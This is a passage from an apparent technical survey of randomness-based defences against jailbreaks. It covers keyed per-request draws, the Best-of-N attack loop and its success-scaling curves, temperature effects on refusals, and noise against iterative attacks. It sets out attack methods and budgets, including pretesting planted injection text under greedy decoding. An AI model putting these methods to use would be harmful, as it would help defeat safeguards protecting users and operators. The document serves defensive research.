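A fixed draw works only until the attacker can get a new one. If the service draws a variant for each session, the attacker can start another session. If it draws one for each account, sending the same input once from each of 22 accounts gives the same 90% chance of success as fresh draws would. An attacker with ten tailored inputs can instead try them all from one account. When draws are tied to accounts, an attacker with extra accounts can therefore choose whichever schedule suits the attack.

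Organized groups can obtain large numbers of accounts. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure of a campaign to copy Claude's abilities that conducted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Those accounts served a different purpose, but a search over ten variants would need only a tiny fraction of that number.

The operator could instead use one draw for the whole service and change it once a day. An attacker would then gain nothing from extra accounts until the next change, although one who tried the same input daily would still have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten days. But an input that works for one person would work for everyone that day.

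The timing of the random draw matters most for instructions planted on a web page. If an attack works on 10% of draws and 10,000 agents read the page, it succeeds against about 1,000 of them when each session has its own draw. When the whole service shares one draw per day, it succeeds against all of them or none. The average is the same, but with a shared daily draw the attacker can test the text on a private account and publish it only on a day when it works.

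### Draws computed from the request

Keyed randomness ties the draw to the text of the request instead of to an account or a date. The server normalizes the request, for example by removing differences in capitalization and spacing. It then combines the result with a secret key *k* in a pseudorandom function *F*, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key:

variant = F(k, normalized request) mod 10

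The server divides the number from a keyed draw by ten, and the remainder selects one of ten variants, numbered 0 to 9. Sengupta and colleagues argue that switching between variants has to be random because attackers will eventually learn any predictable pattern. A keyed draw is deterministic, but only the server, which holds the key, can predict it.

With keyed randomness, an exact repeat always reaches the same variant, even from a different account, so an attacker with one input still has a 10% chance of success. An attacker with ten tailored inputs can't rule out variants one by one, because each input is a different text and gets its own draw. The chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is 65%, the same as with fresh draws, and resending the same texts doesn't raise it. Against these two attackers, keyed randomness combines the advantages of both schedules.

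Keyed randomness is weak against rewording. If the attacker can change a few words without spoiling the input's effect, each new wording gets a new draw, and ten wordings again bring the chance of success to 65%. The attacker therefore has to find another wording that works instead of resending the same request, but this takes very little effort if a program can do the rewording.

Watermarking, which hides a detectable statistical signature in a model's text, already uses keyed draws. The watermark in *TextSeal* (2026), for example, computes a number between 0 and 1 from a secret key, the most recent tokens and a candidate next token. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) points out that sampling with such numbers under a fixed key gives the same completion every time for the same prompt.

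In *SOLO*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how far this holds in vLLM, a program for serving language models. They asked a small Qwen model each trivia question ten times. All ten short answers were identical for 36% of the questions without a watermark and for 99.9% with vLLM's default watermark. On math problems, the figure with the watermark was only 8%, because the software switches to true randomness whenever a sequence of four tokens recurs within an answer, and longer answers contain more repetition.

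Adding a random string to each prompt lowered the share of trivia questions with ten identical answers, but only to 81%. The watermark takes its random numbers from the last four tokens of the answer, so different prompts can still produce the same numbers. This suggests that rewording a prompt does not necessarily give an attacker new random numbers under a keyed defense. Rewording can still succeed by changing the model's probabilities, and Guo and colleagues did not test harmful requests.

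Keyed sampling also causes problems for honest users. Some ask a question several times to see how consistent the answers are. In the trivia test, agreement among the ten answers normally helped predict whether the majority was right, but under the default watermark it predicted no better than chance. *GumbelSoft* (2024) notes that people may also get frustrated when they ask for recommendations again and receive the same ones.

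### Rewording attacks on a private database

The closest precedent for a rewording attack comes from Diffix, a system that answers statistical questions about private data and adds noise to the counts. If Diffix added fresh noise each time, an analyst could repeat a query many times and average the noise away. Diffix therefore makes the noise "sticky", so the same query always gets the same noise.

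Stickiness alone would not stop an analyst who varies the query. *Diffix-Birch* (2018), which describes one version of the system, gives the example of an analyst who wants the exact number of people in a computer science department. The analyst asks how many members are 30 and how many are not, adds the two counts, and repeats this for every other age. The true total is the same each time, but the queries differ, so noise tied to the whole query would average out. Diffix instead adds a separate layer of noise for each condition. The layer for the department is the same in every query, so averaging does not remove it. *When the signal is in the noise* (2018) showed that an analyst could still cancel part of the noise by combining several queries, and could get independent noise samples by writing logically equivalent ones. In *Diffix Elm* (2022), a later version, one layer depends on the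 people a query selects, so it stays the same however the analyst describes them. This version also restricts the query language to leave fewer ways to ask for the same thing.

A language model's operator cannot restrict English in this way, but could tie the draw to a request's topic instead of its wording. Rewording a request without changing its topic would then not give the attacker a new draw. But the draw for each topic would be fixed, so an attacker with ten tailored inputs could again search by elimination.

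Fairness researchers have faced the same difficulty. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) studies how to replace a random classifier with a deterministic one that makes the same decisions on average. An earlier method tended to give similar people very different predictions, which is unfair and rewards those who change small details to get a better result. The paper proposes keeping predictions similar for similar inputs, but this requires a measure of similarity. For jailbreaks, that measure would have to rate differently worded versions of the same attack as similar.

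## Best-of-N attacks and how success grows with attempts

The Best-of-N attack is about the simplest way to reword a request automatically. It changes letters at random and relies on making many attempts rather than searching for good wordings.

### The attack and its first results

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, introduced the attack in December 2024. It is a loop with four steps:

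1. Change the harmful request at random, for example by shuffling letters within words, switching capitals and lowercase, or replacing a few characters, while keeping it readable.
2. Send the result to the model.
3. Ask a second model to judge whether the answer is harmful.
4. Stop if it is. Otherwise return to the original request and start again, until the budget of *N* attempts runs out.

The attack needs only black-box access. A failed attempt has no influence on the next one, so thousands can run in parallel.

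Hughes and colleagues tried the attack on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, with up to 10,000 attempts each. They sampled at temperature 1 and manually checked every answer the judge flagged. The attack succeeded for 89% of the requests on GPT-4o, 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet once, in the original wording, worked for only 0.6%. Much of the gain came in the first 100 attempts, which were enough to reach 41% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 50% on GPT-4o at a cost of $9.

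The same idea worked on other kinds of input. Hughes and colleagues put requests into images with random fonts, colors and positions, and got harmful answers from GPT-4o for 56% of the requests within 7,200 attempts. Combining random changes with a stronger prompt reduced the number of attempts needed. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reaching a 74% success rate took about 6,000 attempts with random changes alone, but 274 with a long prefix of examples in which an assistant complies with harmful requests.

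For most models, success followed a simple curve:

−log(ASR@N) = aN^(−b)

The constants *a* and *b* are fitted to each model. This is a power law, so it is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A curve through the two Claude 3.5 Sonnet figures, 41% and 78%, has *a* ≈ 3.2 and *b* ≈ 0.28. On that curve, success would be 62% after 1,000 attempts and 88% after 100,000, and reaching 99% would take about a billion. When Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the result after 10,000, they were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points for text. Their forecasts were consistently too low for the models where the attack's final success rate was highest.

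### Newer models

The models in that experiment are now old. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on three small open models, also from 2024, without added defenses. With 100 attempts, the attack succeeded for 89% of requests on Llama-3.1-8B, 92% on Qwen2.5-7B and 62% on Gemma-2-9B.

Recent commercial models resist simple disguises much better. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) applied six fixed disguises, including ciphers and role-play framings, to 7,826 harmful requests. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The disguises succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. Attacks that revised the prompt after each refusal did far better, and the strongest succeeded for 8.5% of requests on Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Fable 5.

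Franco did not test random character changes, so these figures are only weak evidence of how well Best-of-N would work. If random variations succeeded as often on average as the disguises did on Opus 4.8, 100 attempts per request would succeed on at most 16% of requests, and 10,000 attempts could succeed on almost 100%. A low success rate on single attempts is therefore little help in predicting how often a very persistent attacker would succeed, unless we also know how the successes are spread across requests.

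Developers could publish attack success rates for different numbers of attempts, but few do. VentureBeat compared four developers and found that only Anthropic showed how the success rate of prompt injections grows with repeated attempts.

### Why averaging over unequal requests slows the growth

If every request had the same per-attempt success rate *p*, ASR@N would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ and would approach 100% quickly. Zhang and colleagues found that 4.3% of individual attempts on Gemma-2-9B succeeded, and that 100 attempts were enough to succeed on 62% of the requests. If the requests had been equally difficult, that figure would have been 99%. Prompt injection shows a similar gap. In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a very strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with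 ten and 63% with 100. Equal difficulty would have given 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100.

The attacker succeeds on the easy requests first, then uses most attempts on the hard ones. Suppose a test set has four equal groups of requests, with success rates of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% per attempt. ASR@N is then 19% after 10 attempts, 43% after 100, 68% after 1,000 and 91% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds roughly one more group's worth of successes.

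Hughes and colleagues found that requests that needed more attempts on one model tended to need more on others. The rank correlation between two models was typically 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would mean that both ranked the requests in the same order by attempts needed.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this explanation into a forecasting method. They assume that *p* varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average success rate is α/(α + β). A request with success rate *p* survives *N* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, and averaging this over the distribution gives

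ASR@N = 1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

where B(α, β) is the beta function, the integral of x^(α−1) (1 − x)^(β−1) from 0 to 1. The *N* ends up beside β because the distribution already contains a power of (1 − *p*), and surviving *N* attempts raises that power by *N*.

With α = 1 and β = 99, the average success rate is 1% and the formula simplifies to N/(N + 99). After 100 attempts per request, the attacker has broken 50% of the requests, compared with 63% if every request had *p* = 1%. The last column of the table shows a more uneven distribution with the same average.

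| Attempts | Every request at 1% | α = 1, β = 99 | α = 0.2, β = 19.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 91% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 99% | 71% |

A test with one attempt per request can't distinguish these three cases. For large *N*, the share of unbroken requests shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), so attack success grows more slowly when α is smaller. This matches the power law of Hughes and colleagues with *b* = α, because −log(ASR@N) is close to the share of unbroken requests when that share is small.

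Feng and colleagues tested the Beta method with three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which uses each request's observed success rate as its true rate, was off by 12 points. It underestimates the attacker because it treats a request with no success in 100 attempts as one that will never succeed. For random character changes on GPT-4.1-mini, the true ASR@1000 was 93% according to one judge, while the simpler method predicted 77% and the Beta method 89%.

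The ranking of attacks also changed with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random character changes did worse on a single attempt than a trained model that writes adversarial text. Random changes had overtaken the trained model by the 15th attempt, and after 1,000 attempts their success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for the trained model.

### Separating the variation from the sample

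The Beta model treats an attempt as one draw, but it really contains two. The attacker draws a variation of the request, and the model then samples an answer. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, separates them by considering *N* variations with *M* answers sampled for each, or *N* × *M* attempts in total. The probability that one sampled answer is harmful is

p = exp(−A − H/T)

capped at 1, where *T* is the temperature. The formula borrows from the physics of particles that escape over an energy barrier with the help of heat. *A* is a base barrier that belongs to the request and stays the same for every variation. *H* is an extra barrier drawn at random for each variation, and a favorable variation has a low one. Its average size depends on the request, because some requests are more susceptible to random changes than others.

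Five numbers describe how a model behaves over a whole set of requests: the mean and spread of the base barrier, the mean and spread of susceptibility on a logarithmic scale, and the correlation between the two. Biroli fitted them to five open models:

| Model | Base barrier, mean | Base barrier, spread | Susceptibility, mean | Susceptibility, spread | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, without safety training | 0.56 | 0.25 | 2.03 | 0.84 | −0.33 |
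| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 0.72 | −1.97 | 1.76 | −0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1.81 | 0.63 | −0.90 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2.14 | 1.29 | −2.09 | 1.11 | −0.22 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2.68 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.36 | −0.46 |

The attack's success depends much more on the choice of variation on Llama than on Gemma. For a typical request on Gemma, the most effective variation gets a harmful answer only 7% of the time, but most variations come close to that. On Llama, the most effective variation would work 63% of the time, while one with an average extra barrier would work less than once in a thousand samples. Averaged over variations, the two models have similar success rates, at about 5% and 6%. An attacker therefore gains much more by changing the input on Llama than on Gemma, where sampling the same input again is almost as good.

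If both take the same compute, trying a new variation is never worse than sampling an old one again, because a variation that has just failed is more likely to be a bad one. This is the same convexity that made fresh draws better than a fixed draw for an attacker who repeats one input. But an attacker who runs the model privately can save compute by sampling repeatedly from an input the model has already processed. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Biroli calculates that about four samples per variation are best if processing a new input takes as much compute as generating one answer.

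Most of Biroli's experiments added random noise to the language model's internal representation of the request instead of changing characters. Adding noise this way requires access to the model. In a check on 100 requests with character changes, the fitted numbers were different, but the statistical model still reproduced success rates for up to 100 variations and 50 samples with an average error of 1.7 percentage points.

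Biroli also tested how well the model extrapolates. For the two Qwen models with safety training, Biroli fitted it to 400 requests with 100 variations each, then tried 10,000 variations with one sample each in a separate run. Under three ways of judging harm, the predicted share of unbroken requests was typically off by a factor of 1.05 to 1.2. The Beta model was off by a factor of 1.3 to 1.9, and a power law by 1.4 to 20.

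The barriers in the table come from a lenient judge, so they do not measure real harm. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, this judge flagged 4.4% of the answers, while a stricter judge flagged 0.3% of the same answers. Biroli labeled a sample by hand and found that 14% of the lenient judge's flags were correct, compared with 79% of the stricter judge's. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on the judge in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, where they sent each request unchanged 100 times to Llama 2. A search for refusal phrases counted every request as broken, and a stricter judge counted half of them.

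### The dispute over the shape of the curve

Biroli found that the power-law exponent keeps rising with the number of attempts, so each tenfold increase in attempts reduces the share of unbroken requests by a larger factor than the last. With a constant exponent, the factor would stay the same. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 variations to 0.89 at 3,000. Ten times as many attempts would leave 47% of the remaining requests unbroken at an exponent of 0.33, but only 13% at 0.89. With the stricter judge, the exponent rose from 0.13 to 0.65.

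An attacker who makes many attempts therefore succeeds more often than a power law fitted to a few attempts predicts. In Biroli's model, this happens because extremely hard requests are rarer than the Beta distribution assumes. The original experiment's results fit this pattern. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low where success was highest, and their curve for GPT-4o bent slightly away from the straight line.

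Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, describe an even faster change. They sampled many answers to each request, with and without an added string of text designed to weaken refusals. After *k* samples, the share of unbroken requests in their model is approximately

C k^(−ν) e^(−μk)

where *C*, ν and μ are constants. If μ is zero, this is a power law. If μ is positive, the exponential factor eventually dominates and the remaining requests fall quickly. That happens when even the safest request has some minimum chance of producing a harmful answer. If no request had a success rate below 1%, for example, every further 100 samples would leave at most 37% of the remaining requests unbroken. With the added string, the curve for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct departed clearly from a power law, while that for the stronger GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to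 one.

Biroli argues that such an exponential drop can come from the finite size of the test set. Once the attacker has broken nearly all the other requests, the average depends on the hardest one, whose chance of resisting every attempt shrinks exponentially. In Biroli's data, the drop began at about 100 variations for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with the lenient judge. It began earlier in smaller random subsets of the requests, as this explanation predicts. Judging errors contributed too. Among the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of the 97 answers that only the lenient judge had flagged were harmful, so false alarms gave these requests an artificial minimum success rate.

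This accounts for the drop in Biroli's own experiment but does not refute Halder and colleagues. A string that weakens refusals also raises the success rate of the hardest request in the set, so both explanations predict an earlier drop under a stronger attack. Larger test sets could distinguish between them. As researchers add requests, the drop should move to higher numbers of attempts if it is an artifact, but stay in place if there is a true minimum success rate.

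The curve may look different when effort is measured another way. In *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026) compare four types of attack by the computation they use instead of the number of attempts. On their project page, they propose a saturating exponential curve, which rises quickly and then levels off.

### Many different attempts against a deterministic model

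Making the model deterministic does not stop a Best-of-N attack. With greedy decoding, a given variation of a request either always works or never does. But if a share *q* of all variations works, an attacker who tries *N* of them at random succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ, just as if the model were random. The attacker also has plenty of variations to try, since a request with 60 letters can be capitalized in 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, ways.

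Hughes and colleagues confirmed this by running the text attack again at temperature 0. After 10,000 attempts, the success rate for Claude 3 Opus was only 0.7 percentage points lower than at temperature 1. The largest drop was 27.7 points, for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Sending the unchanged request up to 500 times at temperature 0 barely raised the success rate, so most of the attack's success must have come from changing the input. The services were not perfectly deterministic even at temperature 0, but Hughes and colleagues considered the remaining numerical noise a minor factor.

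They also took variations that had worked once and sent each another 100 times. At temperature 1, these produced harmful answers only 15% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which means that many of the original successes had needed a lucky sample as well as a favorable input. At temperature 0, most variations worked either nearly every time or almost never.

Biroli's formula cannot describe this case. As *T* approaches zero, *H*/*T* grows without limit, and the predicted success rate falls to zero for every variation with an extra barrier. Biroli tested the formula only at temperatures between 0.5 and 1.5.

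The attacker needs the input, the model or both to vary between attempts. Zhang and colleagues discovered this through a mistake in their own experiment. They had sent a fixed prompt 100 times to a model at temperature 0, so they were essentially repeating one attempt. They now recommend counting the distinct responses to each request as a check.

An operator could try to remove the differences between variations by normalizing the input before the model sees it. Zhang and colleagues converted text to lowercase, standardized its characters and collapsed extra spaces, but no two of the attack's variations became identical, presumably because the shuffled and replaced letters remained. The attacker would therefore still get a new draw for each variation if a keyed draw were computed from this normalized text.

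## How much sampling temperature helps the attacker

A Best-of-N attack changes the input and samples a new answer on each attempt. An attacker can also resubmit the same input, and then any success must come from random decoding. How often this works depends on the number of attempts and, to a lesser extent, on the temperature.

### A refusal that holds 99 times in 100

Suppose that a reply to a harmful request opens with either a refusal or compliance, and that the opening determines the rest of the answer. If the model refuses with probability 0.99 at temperature 1, it refuses every time under greedy decoding. It would do the same if the probability were 0.51, so a tester who looks at one greedy answer can't tell the two cases apart. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, object to such safety tests because they record zero risk whenever the greedy answer is safe,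 however likely a harmful answer is under sampling.

Temperature changes the odds between the two openings. If refusal is favored by 99 to 1 at temperature 1, it is favored by 99^(1/T) to 1 at temperature *T*:

| Temperature | Odds of refusal | Success per attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | certain | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 9,801 to 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
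| 1 | 99 to 1 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 2 | about 10 to 1 | 9% | 62% | almost 100% |

Raising the temperature moves the odds of compliance closer to even, so it helps the attacker only when the model is more likely to refuse than to comply. If a good jailbreak has already brought the odds of compliance to 9 to 1, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers them to 3 to 1 and reduces the success rate from 90% to 75%. Greedy decoding would raise the success rate to 100%.

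### How often the same request gets a different decision

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested how stable refusals are by sending 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labeled each answer as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model, the 20 answers did not all get the same label.

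The next table shows how often the label changed among the five answers at a single temperature.

| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 5% | 10% | 11% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 13% | 17% | 24% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12% | 18% | 19% | 18% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9% | 15% | 20% | 23% |

The column for temperature 0 should contain only zeros. Larsen attributes the changes there to rounding differences on the graphics processors, which can change the model's choice between two almost equally likely tokens. Llama's greedy answers matched word for word for 73% of requests, but Qwen 2.5's did for only 18%.

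A changed label doesn't always mean an attacker got anything useful. Many answers moved only between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of requests with a change fell from 25% to 11%. The instability was also concentrated in requests for copyrighted text, where it is debatable whether an answer does harm. For 89% of the 112 copyright requests, no single label applied to at least 16 of the 20 answers. None of the 15 self-harm requests was that unstable.

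Larsen estimates that an attacker would need a median of two queries to get full compliance, counting only the 454 combinations of request and model that produced it at least once. The other 87% of combinations never produced full compliance in 20 answers. Asking again therefore works quickly on a minority of requests, as one would expect if success rates vary widely between requests.

### One hundred answers from Llama 2

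Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2-7B at temperature 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. When the model answered each request once, none of their three automatic checks found a success. When it answered each request 100 times, the search for refusal phrases found a success for every request, and a classifier trained on human preferences found one for 80% of them. A stricter judge, a model that rated whether answers were specific and convincing, found one for half. An informal manual review put the share at about 42%.

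The search for refusal phrases counts any answer without a listed phrase as a success, even an incoherent one that only repeats words from the request. The 100% result therefore means that sampling eventually produced an answer without a standard refusal for every request, not that the attacker got help with every request. The gap between 100% and 50% consists of requests whose non-refusals the model judge did not count as successes.

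The remaining 50% is still a large increase from zero. If every request had the same success rate, a rate of 0.7% per attempt would produce 50% success after 100 attempts. At that rate, testing one answer for each of the 50 requests would find no successes about 71% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful answers rare without eliminating them, but they treat this as a hypothesis because some successes could be judging errors.

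The same gap creates work for an attacker, who has to pick out the few useful answers from a hundred. Searching for refusal phrases would not identify them reliably, so the attacker would have to read the answers or use a better judge.

### Splitting a budget between better inputs and more answers

Many attacks put nearly all their effort into improving the input, then generate a single greedy answer at the end. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, asked whether this is a good use of computation. They treat improving and sampling as two expenses that share one budget *B*:

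Σₜ (Cₜ + nₜ S) ≤ B

Here *C*ₜ is the cost of improvement step *t*, *n*ₜ is the number of answers the attacker samples after that step, and *S* is the average cost of an answer. The attacker chooses the number of steps and every *n*ₜ to get the most harmful answer the budget allows.

Sampling an answer takes much less computation than a step of either attack considered here. One step of GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to tune a string of tokens added to the request, takes as much computation as sampling 92 answers of 256 tokens. One step of PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request, takes as much as sampling 35. A GCG run of 250 steps therefore uses as much computation as sampling about 23,000 answers, after which the standard procedure samples only one.

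The researchers applied five attacks to 100 harmful requests and sampled answers at temperature 0.7. They compared three schedules: sampling only from the final input, spreading the samples evenly over all steps, and dividing them among the last few steps. All three performed similarly and did far better than a single greedy answer. With the same amount of computation, sampling raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points. An attacker could also match the harm from the single greedy answer with up to 100 times less computation, typically by running fewer improvement steps and sampling 100 to 200 answers.

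Sampling also changed which model looked safer. With one answer per request, GCG succeeded on 25% of requests against Gemma 3 1B and 32% against Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 answers per request, it succeeded on 73% against Gemma and 65% against Llama.

These gains arose partly because optimizing the input often helped little. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently found inputs that worked better than the first one. Even GCG mainly made refusals less frequent, without making the other answers more harmful. An attacker could therefore stop optimizing early and sample more answers instead, a trade-off similar to the one between variations and samples in Biroli's model.

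It is unclear how far the results apply to commercial services. All four models were open and had at most 8 billion parameters. Two of them had extra protection, and GCG with 50 answers succeeded on only 12% of requests for one and 37% for the other. The comparison also measures attacks by the computation they use, which suits an attacker who runs the model privately. On a hosted service, the operator can log each of 200 answers, charge for it or use it as grounds for a ban.

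False alarms explain only part of the gain. Human labelers agreed with the judge on 59% of the greedy answers it had flagged, and on 54% of flagged answers from runs where it had flagged only one sample. Correcting for false alarms lowered GCG's success on Llama 3.1 8B from 32% to 25% with one answer, and from 65% to 62% with 50. The second correction is small because most successful runs contained several flagged answers, which are unlikely to all be false alarms if the judge's errors are independent. If the judge tends to wrongly flag every answer to certain requests, the true figure would be lower than 62%.

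### Raising the temperature

Attacks through decoding settings date back to at least 2023. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) credit Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) with showing that changing temperature and similar settings can disrupt the safety training of open models. The 2023 work did not combine these changes with attacks that improve the input.

Beyer and colleagues separated the effect of temperature from that of repetition by sampling up to 1,000 answers to each unchanged request:

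| Model | One greedy answer | One answer at 0.7 | 1,000 answers at 0.7 | 1,000 answers at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 12% | 61% | 71% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 8% | 7% | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B with a defense called circuit breakers | 1% | 1% | 9% | 13% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover after starting to comply | 0% | 0% | 9% | 9% |

A single sampled answer was no more dangerous than a greedy one. Most of the attacker's gain came from sampling repeatedly, and raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 added at most 10 points. On Llama 3.1 8B, success peaked near temperature 1 and dropped sharply at higher temperatures as the answers became incoherent. Incoherence may also explain why Llama complied least often at temperature 1.0, the highest that Larsen tested.

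The temperature at which answers become incoherent depends on how the service excludes unlikely tokens. Beyer and colleagues did not exclude any tokens. Howard and colleagues found that at temperature 2, Llama 3.1 8B produced almost only garbled text with ordinary top-p sampling, but stayed coherent with a newer method that adapts the cutoff to the shape of the distribution.

Higher temperatures weakened refusals even when only coherent answers were counted. For each of seven open models, Howard and colleagues took the requests that the model refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten answers to each request. At temperature 1, between 3% and 17% of these requests got at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal. At temperature 2, the range was 15% to 38%. These figures overstate the harm, because some of the requests were harmless and the models had refused them by mistake.

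For inputs that already contain a jailbreak, temperature has no consistent effect. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, tested four attacks on five open models and found that varying the model's temperature between 0 and 1 changed the success rate by at most 18 points, sometimes up and sometimes down. Mixed results are plausible if only some of the jailbreaks had made compliance more likely than refusal, since a higher temperature moves the odds closer to even. The judge's temperature mattered more. Raising it from 0 to 1 lowered measured success by up to 54 points when an attack had to pass ten judgments in a row.

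*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) also found no clear trend when the model took on different personas. Success rates were low, between 0% and 18%. As the temperature rose, the differences between personas shrank for one attack and grew for another.

### When greedy decoding locks in a harmful answer

With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 16 of the 100 requests. With sampling at temperature 1, it did so 12% of the time on average, so an attacker who sends each request once has roughly the same chance of success either way. An attacker who sends each request 1,000 times can get harmful answers to 71 of the requests under sampling, but to only 16 under greedy decoding if the computation is exactly repeatable.

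But those 16 requests produce a harmful answer every time anyone sends them. Joshi and colleagues point out that determinism makes an exploit reliable once somebody has found it. The finder can publish the input, and it will work for anyone using the same model and settings.

Attackers who plant instructions for other people's agents benefit most from this reliability. Suppose 10,000 agents read the planted text in identical contexts, and the attack's success depends only on which of two openings the model chooses for its response. If the text succeeds 60% of the time at temperature 1, sampling gives the attacker about 6,000 victims, while greedy decoding gives all 10,000. If it succeeds only 40% of the time, sampling gives about 4,000 victims and greedy decoding gives none. An attacker who can test the text on the same greedy model beforehand will publish only a version that works. In practice,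 the agents' tasks and earlier messages differ, so some variation would remain without sampling.

### What a provider gains by fixing or hiding the temperature

When a service accepts only its default temperature, attackers can't increase the randomness or use greedy decoding. The cap on randomness matters mainly where the text would stay coherent at higher temperatures. A default of 1 is still close to the temperature at which repeated sampling worked best on Llama 3.1 8B.

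A lower default temperature would slow attackers down somewhat. On Llama 3.1 8B, 1,000 answers at temperature 0.7 succeeded on 61% of requests. An attacker at temperature 1 would need about 200 answers to do as well, based on interpolation between the results that Beyer and colleagues report for 100 and 1,000 answers. The same comparison on Gemma 3 1B gives about 400 answers. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 would therefore multiply the number of attempts an attacker needs by roughly two to five.

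Setting the default temperature to zero would remove most of the attacker's benefit from repeating a prompt. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models at temperature 0. Pairs of answers to the same prompt matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Users would lose the variety they may want for creative work, and attackers could still get different answers by changing the input.

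Hiding the temperature achieves very little, because an attacker can resend a request and count the successes without knowing it.

A provider could instead make only the refusal decision deterministic. Howard and colleagues propose a method that first generates a few tokens greedily. If they match the opening of a known refusal, the model continues greedily and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the tokens and samples an answer as usual. This added 2% to 4% to the typical response time for requests that the model did not refuse. At temperature 2 without the method, 15–38% of the requests that the model refused under greedy decoding got something other than a refusal within ten samples. The method reduced this to 2–12%. It cannot help when the greedy answer is harmful, and an attacker who rewords the request gets a new greedy decision each time.

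## Noise against attackers who improve an input step by step

Unlike attackers who only repeat a request, with or without random changes, many attackers learn from failed attempts. They change an input slightly, check whether the change brought the model closer to a harmful answer, keep the better version and continue from there. Randomness can mislead them, because a worse input sometimes scores better by luck.

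### How noise corrupts a comparison

Suppose a service reports the probability that its answer will open with "Sure", and an attacker uses this probability as a score. Without noise, the attacker can tell which of two inputs is better by reading each score once. Suppose instead that readings vary around the true score with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that the two true scores differ by 0.01. The difference between two readings then has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2, or about 0.07, which is seven times the difference the attacker wants to detect. The better input gets the higher reading only 56% of the time.

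The attacker can take *k* readings of each input and compare the averages. For the true difference to equal two standard deviations of the difference between averages, *k* must satisfy

0.01 = 2 × 0.05 × √(2/k)

which gives *k* = 200, or 400 queries for a single comparison.

| Readings of each input | Chance of choosing the better one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 50 | 84% |
| 200 | 98% |

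For noise with standard deviation σ and a true difference Δ, the same calculation gives

k = 8 (σ/Δ)²

Doubling the noise therefore quadruples the number of readings the attacker needs, and so does halving the difference between the inputs' scores. The attacker can reduce that number by making larger changes that raise the score more. Confirming a gain of 0.05 takes 8 readings of each input, compared with 200 for a gain of 0.01.

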